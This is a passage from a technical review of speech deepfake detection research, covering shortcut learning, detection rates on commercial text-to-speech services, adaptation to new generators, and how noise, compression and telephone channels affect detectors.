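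Detectors can also learn to rely on watermarks, the inaudible signals that some speech generators add to their output so that others can identify it later. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) shows that this can happen when a detector is trained on watermarked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech. Removing the watermark then helps a fake pass as human, and adding one to a human recording can get it flagged as fake. The detector may also miss speech from a new service that uses no watermark. Fraunhofer AISEC reports that retraining with the watermark on both synthetic and human speech solved the problem, which is the same remedy as giving both equal amounts of silence.

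### How to test for a shortcut

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) planted clues on purpose by altering one property of ASVspoof 2019 LA at a time. For example, they might add noise to all the synthetic training clips and leave the genuine ones clean, then test the detector both with noise on only the synthetic clips, so that the clue still holds, and with noise on only the genuine ones, so that it is reversed. A detector that has learned the clue will have an EER close to 0% in the first test and close to 100% in the second, while one that ignores it will have about the same EER in both.

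They applied this test to a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a simple statistical classifier, which had an EER of 7.9% on the unaltered data. In a follow-up, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, report results for AASIST trained with RawBoost, a method that randomly distorts the training clips. Each range below covers two experiments, one with altered genuine clips in training and one with altered synthetic clips:

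| Altered property | GMM, clue holds | GMM, clue reversed | AASIST, clue holds | AASIST, clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0–0.2% | over 99% |
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 97.9–100.0% | 0.5–0.9% | 36.0% |
| Non-speech sections blanked | 0.6–2.4% | 81.7–90.5% | 0.6–1.3% | 1.9–27.1% |
| Coarser amplitude steps | 0.4% | 78.8–82.0% | 1.6–2.0% | 1.6–2.3% |
| Loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% | 1.3–2.2% | 7.8–9.9% |

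Both detectors learned the noise clue almost perfectly. The GMM also learned to use the coarser amplitude steps, but AASIST did not. Whether a fault in a dataset becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the detector as well as the data.

A control experiment by Sahidullah and colleagues separates the effect of a shortcut from the effect of unfamiliar noise. When they added noise to both real and synthetic test clips but to no training clips, AASIST had an EER of 14.7%. The noise made AASIST less accurate, but its scores reversed only when a clue was misleading.

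Altering one class of test clips without changing the training data can show which clues a detector learned from the original dataset. Planting a clue in the training data shows only what a detector can learn. Blanking the non-speech sections of genuine test clips raised the GMM's EER to 87.2%, and blanking those of synthetic clips lowered it to 1.8%. Blanking replaces the sound with zeros but keeps the length, so the GMM must have been sensitive to what these sections contained. AASIST's EER barely changed in either case.

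Another method is to train a simple classifier on the suspected clue alone, as Müller and colleagues did with the length of silence. Ideally, this classifier should fail to distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Sahidullah and colleagues built one classifier that used only a clip's estimated noise level and another that used only its proportion of non-speech, then checked how closely the results followed the scores of the actual detectors. For both the GMM and AASIST, the proportion of non-speech was much more strongly linked to the scores than the noise level was.

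Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added silence to the test clips of detectors built on XLS-R. They measured a detection cost, which combines misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold. The table shows the cost on ASVspoof 2019 LA before and after they added four seconds of silence to the end of each synthetic clip. The last column is calculated from the published relative increases:

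| Training data | Alterations during training | Original cost | Cost with added silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | RawBoost | 0.004 | about 0.18 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | RawBoost | 0.006 | about 0.03 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Wider set, including trimming | 0.203 | about 0.28 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | Wider set, including trimming | 0.261 | about 0.20 |

Silence at the start affected the first detector even more, multiplying its cost by about 65. But the detectors normally receive only about four seconds of audio, so this silence may have pushed out most of the speech, which makes the results for silence at the end easier to interpret.

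Rubio and colleagues conclude that more training data does not solve the problem if the new data have the same fault, and the training part of ASVspoof 5 still has unequal silence. However, the additional data reduced the damage considerably. The detection cost rose about 45-fold without them and fivefold with them.

They also conclude that training with trimmed clips stops a detector from relying on the shortcut but makes it less accurate. The loss was large. Even on the clips with added silence, both detectors trained this way performed worse than the corresponding RawBoost detectors. Trimming may not have caused the loss, because the wider set of alterations also included echo, background noise and simulated codecs. Rubio and colleagues report that these detectors lost less accuracy when tested on other datasets, which is the main argument for training them this way.

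### Are new recordings harder or just different?

A detector may fail on a new dataset because the fakes are better or because the clues it learned no longer apply. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separated these possibilities by also training a detector on the new dataset. If that detector does well, the new clips can't be especially hard to classify. Writing "old → new" for a detector trained on the old data and tested on the new, the calculation is:

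```
Total gap      = EER(old → new) − EER(old → old)
Hardness gap   = EER(new → new) − EER(old → old)
Difference gap = EER(old → new) − EER(new → new)
```

The hardness and difference gaps add up to the total gap. Suppose a detector has an EER of 2% on its own dataset and 35% on a new one, and a detector trained on the new data has an EER of 5% on it. The total gap is 33 points, of which 3 are hardness (5 − 2) and 30 are difference (35 − 5).

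The researchers applied this to LCNN, RawNet2 and two detectors based on pretrained models, using ASVspoof 2019 LA as the old dataset. To check the method, they first cut the test clips to a quarter of a second, which should make the task harder. The ranges cover all four detectors, in percentage points:

| New data | Total gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, 0.25-second clips | 17.7 to 33.4 | 8.4 to 30.4 | 3.0 to 16.6 |
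| ASVspoof 2021, telephone channels | 10.7 to 20.5 | −0.6 to 7.2 | 9.9 to 15.9 |
| ASVspoof 2021, other sources and generators | 14.2 to 26.6 | −2.2 to 1.7 | 14.0 to 25.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 30.3 to 78.2 | −6.4 to 0.1 | 30.2 to 79.7 |

Very short clips were harder for every detector. In-the-Wild was no harder than ASVspoof for a detector trained on In-the-Wild, so almost the entire performance gap came from differences between the two datasets. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that larger networks alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that detectors learn features too specific to their training data. The pretrained detectors had the smallest gaps on In-the-Wild, at about 30 points, compared with 78 for LCNN.

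But a low hardness gap does not show that the new fakes are easy to detect. The researchers randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the same speakers and generators could appear in both. A detector trained on In-the-Wild could also learn shortcuts specific to that dataset, such as its fake clips being longer on average, in which case its low error rate would understate how hard the fakes are to detect.

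Silence at the start and end of clips does not explain LCNN's reversed scores on In-the-Wild. The researchers trimmed this silence from all clips before training and testing, yet LCNN's difference gap was 79.7 points. Since an EER cannot be negative, LCNN's average EER on In-the-Wild must have been at least 79.7%, which means its scores were strongly reversed. It must have learned some other misleading clue, which the experiment does not identify.

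A large difference gap does not prove that a detector learned accidental clues. Traces of a particular vocoder are real evidence of synthesis, but they don't help detect a generator that leaves different traces. A detector that relied entirely on such traces could have the same difference gap as one that relied on the microphone or the file format.

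## How well are unseen commercial services detected, and which are hardest?

The most direct evidence comes from a test of nine commercial speech services that Huang and colleagues published in December 2025. They requested 5,000 synthetic clips from each service, half in English and half in Chinese, and ran three detectors on them, all built on XLS-R. The first came from an earlier project, which had trained it on 74,000 hours of audio. Huang and colleagues trained the other two themselves, on 12,000 hours with a more even mix of generators. The table gives the share of clips that each detector correctly labelled synthetic:

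| Service | Earlier detector (2.2 billion parameters) | New detector (317 million) | New detector (965 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Microsoft | 85.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| ElevenLabs | 81.9% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax | 76.5% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 39.9% | 55.9% | 87.3% |
| **Average of all nine** | **86.3%** | **92.8%** | **96.0%** |

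All three detectors caught at least 96% of the clips from the other three services, which belong to Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba. Alibaba also makes Qwen3 TTS, the hardest service in the test to detect.

Without Qwen3, the earlier detector averages 92.1% and the best new one 97.1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 9.7 points to 5.0. The larger of the two new detectors did not always do better than the smaller one. It missed 13.7% of the ElevenLabs clips, while the smaller one missed 7.9%.

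### Versions, voices and languages

Huang and colleagues used the latest version of each service, but for most services they give only a product name, such as "ElevenLabs TTS". Only two names, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS and Qwen3 TTS Flash, identify a particular model. A researcher repeating the test today could not tell whether a different result for ElevenLabs came from a new detector or a new ElevenLabs model.

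Google supplied 274 voices and Microsoft 116, but OpenAI and ElevenLabs supplied only ten each, and Baidu and iFlytek five each. Because the 5,000 ElevenLabs clips share just ten voices, a few difficult voices could account for many of the misses.

The comparison between services may also have been uneven. Huang and colleagues randomly varied pitch, volume and speaking rate where a service let customers adjust them. If a service makes these changes by processing the finished speech, the processing could leave traces that make its clips easier to detect.

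The two new detectors were also trained partly on the Fake-or-Real dataset, which contains older speech from Google and Microsoft, so these services were not entirely new to them. This may help explain why the detection rate for Microsoft rose from 85.4% to 99.9%.

The results also depended on the language:

| Service | Earlier detector, English | Earlier detector, Chinese | Best new detector, English | Best new detector, Chinese |
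|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 80.3% | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ElevenLabs | 64.0% | 99.8% | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax | 74.4% | 78.6% | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 | 37.1% | 42.6% | 76.4% | 98.2% |

The earlier detector missed more than a third of the English clips from ElevenLabs but almost none of the Chinese ones. Even the best detector missed nearly a quarter of Qwen3's English clips. Huang and colleagues suggest that the services' vocoders may leave different traces in different languages, but they did not test this.

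The published commentary lists Microsoft among the services that every detector caught more than 98% of the time, but the four earlier detectors in the detailed results caught between 80% and 97% of its clips. The published Chinese averages also leave out Qwen3, which would lower the earlier detector's average from 95.2% to 89.4%.

### Accuracy on fakes alone

Every clip in the nine-service test was synthetic, so a detector that labeled everything synthetic would have scored 100%. The test measures misses at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but not false alarms.

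In the same paper's results on In-the-Wild, at least, the best new detector did not gain its advantage by flagging everything. At the same threshold, it labelled 98.6% of the clips correctly. About 63% of the clips are genuine, so even if all of its errors were false alarms, it flagged at most 2.3% of the genuine clips. The limit for the earlier detector is about the same.

Some detectors really do flag everything. Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology, runs a leaderboard with 2,262 genuine English clips and 2,262 synthetic ones from about 25 current generators. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the results from October 2026, which include these:

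| Detector | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M (Neural Defend) | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| NII AntiDeepfake | 58.6% | 0.4% |
| LCNN with LFCCs | 0.0% | 100.0% |

LCNN, trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, labelled every clip as synthetic. NII AntiDeepfake comes from the same project as the earlier detector in the nine-service test, but it missed more than half of the synthetic clips from these generators.

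Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, whose two detectors share first place in Podonos's ranking with three errors each. Thirteen of the 28 systems labelled at least 95% of the clips correctly, so the best commercial detectors now catch nearly all the synthetic speech in Podonos's collection. These scores don't show how well the detectors handle unseen services, because Podonos keeps its list of generators secret and publishes no results for individual ones, so outsiders cannot tell which of them a detector had trained on. The genuine clips come from VCTK, LJSpeech and LibriTTS, public corpora that many developers use for training. Most companies run their own detectors and submit the answers, and each sees its score before deciding whether to publish it.

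### SONAR

SONAR, the benchmark on which the small networks of García Martínez-Echevarría and colleagues performed poorly, gives separate results for each generator. In *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, Li, Chen and Wei (2024) built it from 2,274 synthetic clips from nine generators and the same number of genuine clips from LibriTTS. They generated some of the synthetic clips themselves, using OpenAI's service and two open models. The others came from a public test set for ByteDance's Seed-TTS and from the demonstration pages of five research models, where developers are likely to show their best results.

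They trained 11 detectors on WaveFake, the vocoded copies of LJSpeech. These are the EERs of four of them, leaving out AudioGen, which produces environmental sounds instead of speech:

| Generator | Synthetic clips | AASIST | Whisper-large | HuBERT | Wav2Vec2-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptTTS2 | 25 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NaturalSpeech3 | 32 | 46.9% | 34.4% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| VALL-E | 95 | 22.1% | 21.1% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
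| VoiceBox | 104 | 12.5% | 21.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| FlashSpeech | 118 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| XTTS | 600 | 27.0% | 9.7% | 12.3% | 1.3% |
| Seed-TTS | 600 | 34.3% | 40.7% | 11.0% | 39.8% |
| OpenAI | 600 | 48.5% | 71.0% | 43.5% | 21.7% |

The last three detectors use large pretrained speech models. Wav2Vec2-BERT, pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech, had the lowest average EER, at 10.1%. But that average gives the 25 clips from PromptTTS2 as much weight as the 600 from OpenAI. Weighted by the number of clips, the average is 17.6%.

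Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Seed-TTS were hardest to detect because their developers had more advanced models and private training data, which made the speech more realistic. But realism cannot be the whole explanation, because HuBERT had an EER of only 11.0% on the same Seed-TTS clips for which Wav2Vec2-BERT had an EER of 39.8%. Whisper-large tended to rate OpenAI's speech as more human than the real recordings, which suggests that it had learned a misleading clue.

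OpenAI was among the hardest generators to detect in SONAR but among the easiest services in the nine-service test a year later. Both the detectors and OpenAI's model had changed in between. The newer detectors were trained on far more varied data than WaveFake, which may well be the main reason for the different results, but the two studies don't rule out that the newer OpenAI model is easier to detect.

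### Three recent generators and 1,768 listeners

The ranking of generators can reverse even when the clips stay the same. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, turned 4,000 lines of everyday dialogue into speech with each of three open generators. Dia2 can begin speaking before it has the whole sentence, Maya1 uses a language model to predict audio codes, and MeloTTS is a smaller system based on VITS. The EERs were:

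| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R with layer selection | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

MeloTTS was the easiest generator for the Whisper-based detector and the hardest for the two that use XLS-R. It was also the hardest of the seven generators that Liu and Liu left out one at a time. The second detector, with an EER of 27.1%, flagged 85% of genuine speech as synthetic when its threshold was strict enough to let through only 1% of MeloTTS clips.

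The researchers attribute these differences to the generators' designs. Their explanation for MeloTTS is weak because they call it a flow-matching system in some places and VITS-based in others, and VITS works differently. They also don't identify the genuine recordings they used.

Employees of UncovAI, a company that sells a detector, wrote the paper, and they conclude that this detector is nearly perfect on all three generators. For it they report only F1 scores, from 0.985 to 0.999, which combine the share of synthetic clips caught with the share of flagged clips that are synthetic. Without an EER or a false-alarm rate, readers cannot compare the detector properly with the others. They also don't say whether it was trained on speech from these generators.

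People find different generators difficult. In May 2026, Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, reported an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems. These are the shares of fake clips that the players recognised:

| Kind of generator | Recognised by people |
|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% |
| Language models that predict audio codes | 65.9% |
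| Older encoder-decoder models | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching models | 76.8% |
| Generators from ASVspoof 5 | 85.9% |

Players also called 35.9% of the genuine clips fake, so they were only moderately better than chance at distinguishing commercial speech from human speech.

Müller and Choong's own detector was least accurate on language-model generators (83.7%) and diffusion models (84.7%). It was at least 90% accurate on every other kind, including the commercial services that people found hardest, so speech that convinces people can still contain traces that a machine detects. The detector was trained on a mixture of public and private data, and Müller and Choong do not say how much of it came from the generators in the game. Müller also works for Resemble AI, whose speech generator was one of the commercial systems.

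### Why difficulty varies

Generators that share a component, such as a vocoder or audio codec, may leave similar traces. Most mature commercial text-to-speech systems have the same basic design, according to King's *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). Some generators also build on other developers' language models. The open generators Llasa and Chatterbox both build on Meta's LLaMA, and a third, CosyVoice 2, builds on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026).

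Detection of Qwen3 may have improved partly because Qwen3 TTS shares components with CosyVoice 2, another Alibaba system, whose speech Huang and colleagues used to train their detectors. Outsiders can't check whether the two systems share components. Even if they do, that would not be enough to explain the improvement, because the smaller of the two new detectors had the same training data and caught only 55.9% of Qwen3's clips.

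Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, investigated which stage of a generator produces the traces. They started with human recordings and changed one stage at a time, using F5-TTS, an open generator, and two vocoders, BigVGAN and Vocos. These are the EERs of a detector built on XLS-R, which had to distinguish each kind of clip from human recordings:

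| Clip | LibriSpeech speakers | VCTK speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording, resampled only | 45.3% | 51.3% |
| Human spectrogram, BigVGAN vocoder | 38.0% | 45.9% |
| Human spectrogram, Vocos vocoder | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| F5-TTS spectrogram, BigVGAN vocoder | 15.5% | 3.5% |

The detector found little evidence of synthesis when only BigVGAN was used. Most of the evidence appeared only when F5-TTS also generated the spectrogram. With Vocos, the vocoder alone made many of the clips detectable. A service with a very good vocoder may therefore be detectable mainly through its acoustic model, and improving that model could make the service harder to detect. The experiment does not show which features of the generated spectrograms the detector used; they could have been errors in the sound or just differences in rhythm and intonation.

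A company can also replace either component without telling its customers. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, propose a way to notice such changes. They record the values a detector computes just before its final score, then measure how far the distribution of these values for new synthetic speech is from the distribution for older synthetic speech. In tests on 54 text-to-speech systems, speech from the newest systems was generally the furthest away.

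Speech that is new in this sense isn't always hard to detect. In another test, on 12 generators that all imitated the LJSpeech voice, the largest detector had an EER of 0% on every generator, even though speech from the latest ones was still further from the older speech. A developer can use this distance to notice that a service has changed, but needs labelled clips to find out whether the detector has become worse.

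### Adapting a detector to a new service

When a service becomes harder to detect, a few samples may be enough to correct the problem, as they were with the WaveNet voices in Fake-or-Real. Li and colleagues generated 100 more clips with OpenAI's service and used some of them to continue training two detectors. After training on only ten clips, Wav2Vec2-BERT's accuracy on OpenAI's speech rose from 78% to about 97%, and HuBERT's rose from 57% to about 85%. Their performance on other datasets did not change.

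With more clips, HuBERT became less accurate on WaveFake, its original training material, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Adapting the detectors to Seed-TTS helped less and reduced accuracy more on other data. The OpenAI result may also be optimistic, because the service offered only six voices at the time. The detectors could have learned to recognise those voices instead of traces common to all OpenAI voices.

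A later study, *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025), found smaller gains. Its method leaves the detector's weights unchanged. It combines the detector's internal descriptions of a few genuine clips into one typical example and those of a few synthetic clips into another, then classifies each new clip by which example it resembles more. With as few as ten samples, this reduced the EER by up to 32% on Japanese deepfakes and by 20% on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021. The standard detector had an EER of 22.2% on the Japanese clips, so a 32% reduction would leave about 15%. Garg and colleagues repeated each test with 100 random choices of samples, which makes their averages more reliable than a result from a single choice.

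Wang, Ge and Yamagishi used much more speech. They continued training a detector with two billion parameters on clips from different versions of MLAAD, a collection of synthetic speech that grows as new generators appear. These were the EERs on the newest generators:

| Additional synthetic speech | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 6.42% |
| Newest generators, half an hour | 6.35% |
| Newest generators, 8 hours | 0.57% |
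| Second-newest group, 8 hours | 1.52% |
| Oldest group, 8 hours | 3.99% |

Training on half an hour of speech made almost no difference here, although ten clips had been enough for Li and colleagues. Different training settings probably explain much of this gap. Li and colleagues went through their samples 30 times with a learning rate 100 times as high, which lets a detector adapt faster but also makes it more likely to forget what it learned earlier.

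Speech from the second-newest group was nearly as useful as speech from the newest, perhaps because the two groups use similar techniques. Even speech from the oldest generators helped, but some of that benefit may have come from the human speech in the training sets. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi added the same amount of human speech to each set and took it from the corpus they also used for testing.

Shin and colleagues tested whether adaptation carries over to other speakers and other versions of a generator. On LibriSpeech speakers, their detector had an EER of 19.4% with an updated version of F5-TTS. They then trained it further on about 2,600 genuine VCTK clips and the updated generator's versions of them, which lowered the EER to 7.5%. On the original F5-TTS, which they had left out of this training, the EER fell from 15.5% to 5.9%. The updated speech therefore still contained traces that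 the detector could learn. However, the detector's EER on In-the-Wild rose from 7.5% to 9.5%.

All of these methods need speech from the new generator or a similar one, so they don't help with a service that nobody has noticed yet.

### Does a service's fame predict how hard it is to detect?

Nobody has properly tested whether speech from obscure commercial services is harder to detect, since the nine services that Huang and colleagues chose all belong to well-known companies. Their results do show that the company behind a service is a poor guide to how easily its speech is detected. The best detector caught 99.8% of the clips from Alibaba's established service and 87.3% of those from its Qwen3 TTS, while the earlier detector caught 96.1% and 39.9%.

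Huang and colleagues describe established services as easier to detect than a newer generation, which includes ElevenLabs, MiniMax and Qwen3. Most of their results fit that pattern, but GPT-4o mini TTS is also recent, and all three detectors caught at least 98% of its clips.

Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison with more providers in *Echoes*, using AI-generated music. They trained a detector on songs from 11 providers and tested it on a twelfth, then repeated this for each provider. The mean EER was 22.3% for unseen providers, 7.3 percentage points higher than for providers in the training data. The increase ranged from 2.4 to 11.5 points. Music differs from speech in many ways, but the result shows how much the effect of an unseen generator can vary, even among popular systems.

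A well-known service could be easier to detect because researchers are more likely to include it in their training data, or harder to detect because a large company may be able to afford better models. Separating the two effects would require a test that holds out both well-known and obscure services. The studies of Natural Reader, Spik.AI and Replica AI included no well-known service for comparison.

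## What do noise, compression and re-recording do to detection?

Before anyone checks a suspicious clip, it may have passed through a telephone call, a messaging app or a video site, or been re-recorded from a loudspeaker. Each of these steps can remove traces of synthesis or add traces of its own. People can't reliably judge the effect by ear, because some changes they hardly notice cause more detection errors than obvious noise does.

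### How each change alters a recording

Background noise adds its own waveform to that of the speech. Engineers express its strength as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

```
SNR = 10 · log10(speech power / noise power)
```

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Suppose a vocoder leaves a trace 30 dB weaker than the speech. Noise at 20 dB SNR has ten times the power of that trace and can hide it if both occupy the same frequencies, even though the words remain easy to understand.

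A room smears traces over time. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then its reflections from the walls, so the recording is a sum of delayed copies:

```
y(t) = Σ h(k) · x(t − k),   summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …
```

Here x is the original sound and h(k) is the strength of the copy that arrives k samples late. The values of h together form the room impulse response. If the reflections last 0.3 seconds, a click lasting a few milliseconds gains a 0.3-second tail that overlaps the next speech sounds.

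A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 samples per second, which cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz, so a detector loses any evidence above that limit. MP3, AAC and Opus save space by storing less detail where listeners are least likely to notice the loss, such as in a faint sound close in frequency to a loud one, but a detector may depend on that detail.

In a neural codec, one network reduces speech to a short series of codes, and another, the decoder, makes a new waveform from them. Many recent speech generators end with the same kind of decoder, so human speech that has passed through a neural codec can contain some of the same traces as synthetic speech.

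### Background noise and attempts to remove it

Anacin, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Speech Enhancement on Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured how noise affects AASIST, which has convolutional layers but no recurrent layers or pretraining. They trained it on clean clips from ASVspoof 2019 LA and added noise only to the test clips. They also tried to clean the noisy clips with two speech-enhancement networks, SEGAN and MetricGAN+. Without noise, the EER was 1.4%. With cafeteria noise, the EERs were:

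| SNR | Noisy clips | Cleaned with SEGAN | Cleaned with MetricGAN+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 42.6% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| 5 dB | 36.8% | 11.9% | 23.2% |
| 10 dB | 12.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| 15 dB | 7.9% | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| 20 dB | 2.8% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

SEGAN improved detection at every noise level except 20 dB, where cleaning the clips with either SEGAN or MetricGAN+ about doubled the error rate. A user would therefore have to estimate the noise level before deciding whether to clean a recording. MetricGAN+ scored higher on two standard measures of sound quality, but it barely improved detection in heavy cafeteria noise, and it raised the EER from 32.4% to 42.8% with a babble of voices at 0 dB. Anacin and colleagues suggest that MetricGAN+ removes traces of synthesis along with the noise.

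The usual alternative is to add noise to the training clips. Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, tried this with three pretrained models, mixing noise into about half of the training clips. At SNRs of 0 to 10 dB, fine-tuned models had EERs about 10 to 15 points lower than models whose pretrained weights stayed fixed. The fixed models often misclassified noisy human speech as synthetic. The gain was smaller on nearly clean clips, which suggests that fine-tuning helped with noise in particular. But the test noise came from the same collection as the training noise, so unfamiliar noise might cause more errors.

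Adding noise to the training clips can also make a detector less accurate. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, trained a Whisper-based detector with random noise and changes of speed and volume, then tested it on speech from commercial services absent from the training data. These distortions raised its EER from 1.2% to 2.3% on unaltered clips, and from 3.6% to 4.7% on clips with the same kinds of distortion as in training. The researchers kept the part of Whisper that processes the sound fixed, so the detector could adapt less than the fine-tuned models in the previous study, which may explain the opposite result.

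### Filters, echoes and changes of speed

In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) applied 18 kinds of change to clips from WaveFake and tested ten detectors trained on unaltered clips from the same dataset. They concentrated on changes that left the sound quality acceptable. Most of the detectors handled noise well but did much worse with compression or with changes of pitch and speed.

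The detectors had different weaknesses. Two CNNs, one with LFCCs and one with spectrograms as input, did badly when a filter removed the high frequencies. Several pretrained detectors did worse when a filter removed the low ones. A single echo after 0.1 seconds cut the accuracy of a wav2vec 2.0 detector from 98.7% to 55.8%, while the two CNNs did better. RawNet2, the only one of the older detectors with a recurrent layer, lost accuracy when the researchers replaced part of a clip with silence and as they lengthened the delay of an echo. These tests used one woman's voice and familiar vocoders, so they show the effect of the changes under otherwise ideal conditions.

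Li and colleagues also altered ElevenLabs clips and submitted them to the company's own detector, which had made no mistakes on noisy and compressed clips in Barrington and colleagues' test. Most kinds of alteration that fooled it did so only when severe. Changing the speed fooled it at every setting they tried, although they used only ten clips per setting.

### Telephone and internet calls

If CNNs depend on high frequencies, a telephone line should be especially harmful to them. But the loss of high frequencies seems to be only part of the problem. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained AASIST on clean clips from ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested it on each transmission condition in the 2021 dataset. They compared it with two simpler classifiers. One used 36 acoustic measurements of each clip, and the other used only the four that describe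 the first formant, the lowest resonance of the mouth and throat. The EERs were:

| Transmission | AASIST | 36 measurements | Four measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722, wideband telephony | 26.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Opus, internet calls | 36.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| G.711 A-law, telephony | 23.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| G.711 μ-law, telephony | 24.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
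| GSM, mobile telephony | 35.8% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Public telephone network | 46.7% | 31.1% | 21.6% |

G.711 removes everything above 4,000 Hz but raised AASIST's EER by less than one point, while Opus, which kept the higher frequencies in this test, raised it by 13 points. AASIST must therefore have been sensitive to something else that Opus, GSM and the telephone network change. The classifier with 36 measurements had its four highest error rates in the four conditions that remove high frequencies, as one would expect if losing those frequencies caused the errors.

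In the first row, AASIST has an EER of 23.7% on untransmitted clips, up from 1.7% for the same detector on the 2019 test clips. *ASVspoof 2021* uses the same generators as the 2019 test, so unseen generators, the explanation Sukhdeve and colleagues give, cannot be the reason for the rise. Over all conditions, this AASIST had an EER of 30.7%, compared with 17.4% in the study by Dar and Ross and 11.5% in a list that Cui and colleagues reproduce. Something may be wrong with this version, so the differences between its rows are more informative than the EERs themselves.

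With the four first-formant measurements, the EER stayed between 22% and 25% in every condition, which is far too high for practical use. Sukhdeve and colleagues suggest using these measurements to help a forensic examiner explain a decision. They also tried codec augmentation, passing training clips through G.711, GSM and Opus. This shrank the gap between the best and worst conditions for the 36-measurement classifier from 13 points to about 2. The test used the same codecs, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would perform with others.

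### MP3, AAC and Opus

Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested the formats people use for everyday files. For each clip and bitrate, they chose MP3, AAC or Opus at random. An uncompressed recording with 16,000 samples per second takes up 256 kilobits per second, so their lowest setting, 12K, keeps about a twentieth of the data. Their baseline detector uses XLS-R and learned only from uncompressed clips in ASVspoof 2019 LA. These are its EERs and those of two detectors without pretraining:

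| Detector | Test data | Uncompressed | 48K | 24K | 12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R baseline | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.34% | 0.83% | 5.65% | 7.97% |
| XLS-R baseline | In-the-Wild | 8.28% | 8.02% | 10.94% | 25.13% |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 0.83% | 1.01% | 2.30% | 13.13% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | ASVspoof 2019 LA | 3.81% | 3.75% | 3.79% | 4.42% |

Compression at 48K barely reduced accuracy, but compression at 12K tripled the baseline's EER on In-the-Wild. RawNet2 was the least accurate of the three detectors on uncompressed clips and the most accurate at 12K. Training with RawBoost's random distortions may explain this, but the study didn't test a RawNet2 trained without them. AASIST and RawNet2 already had EERs of 43% and 37% on uncompressed In-the-Wild clips, so their results on compressed versions of those clips are weak evidence of how compression affects them.

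AASIST's result on Fake-or-Real looks wrong. Its EER fell from 44.1% on the original files to 16.1% at 96K, a setting that barely changed the other detectors' results. Dowerah and colleagues had measured 21.6% on the same dataset, so the 44.1% may reflect how the original files were prepared.

Heavy compression can make genuine speech look synthetic. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, examined clips from ASVspoof 5 that three detectors built on WavLM had all misjudged with high confidence. Many were recordings of human speech compressed with Opus or AMR, a mobile-phone codec. The detectors reacted to codec artefacts throughout these clips.

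The same study tested dynamic-range compression, a separate process that makes loud passages quieter and then raises the overall volume. At a fixed threshold, it roughly doubled the three detectors' false alarms, from 4–5% to 8–12%, but hardly changed the share of synthetic clips they missed. Radio stations and podcast producers routinely process human voices this way.

### Neural codecs and the side effect of training on them

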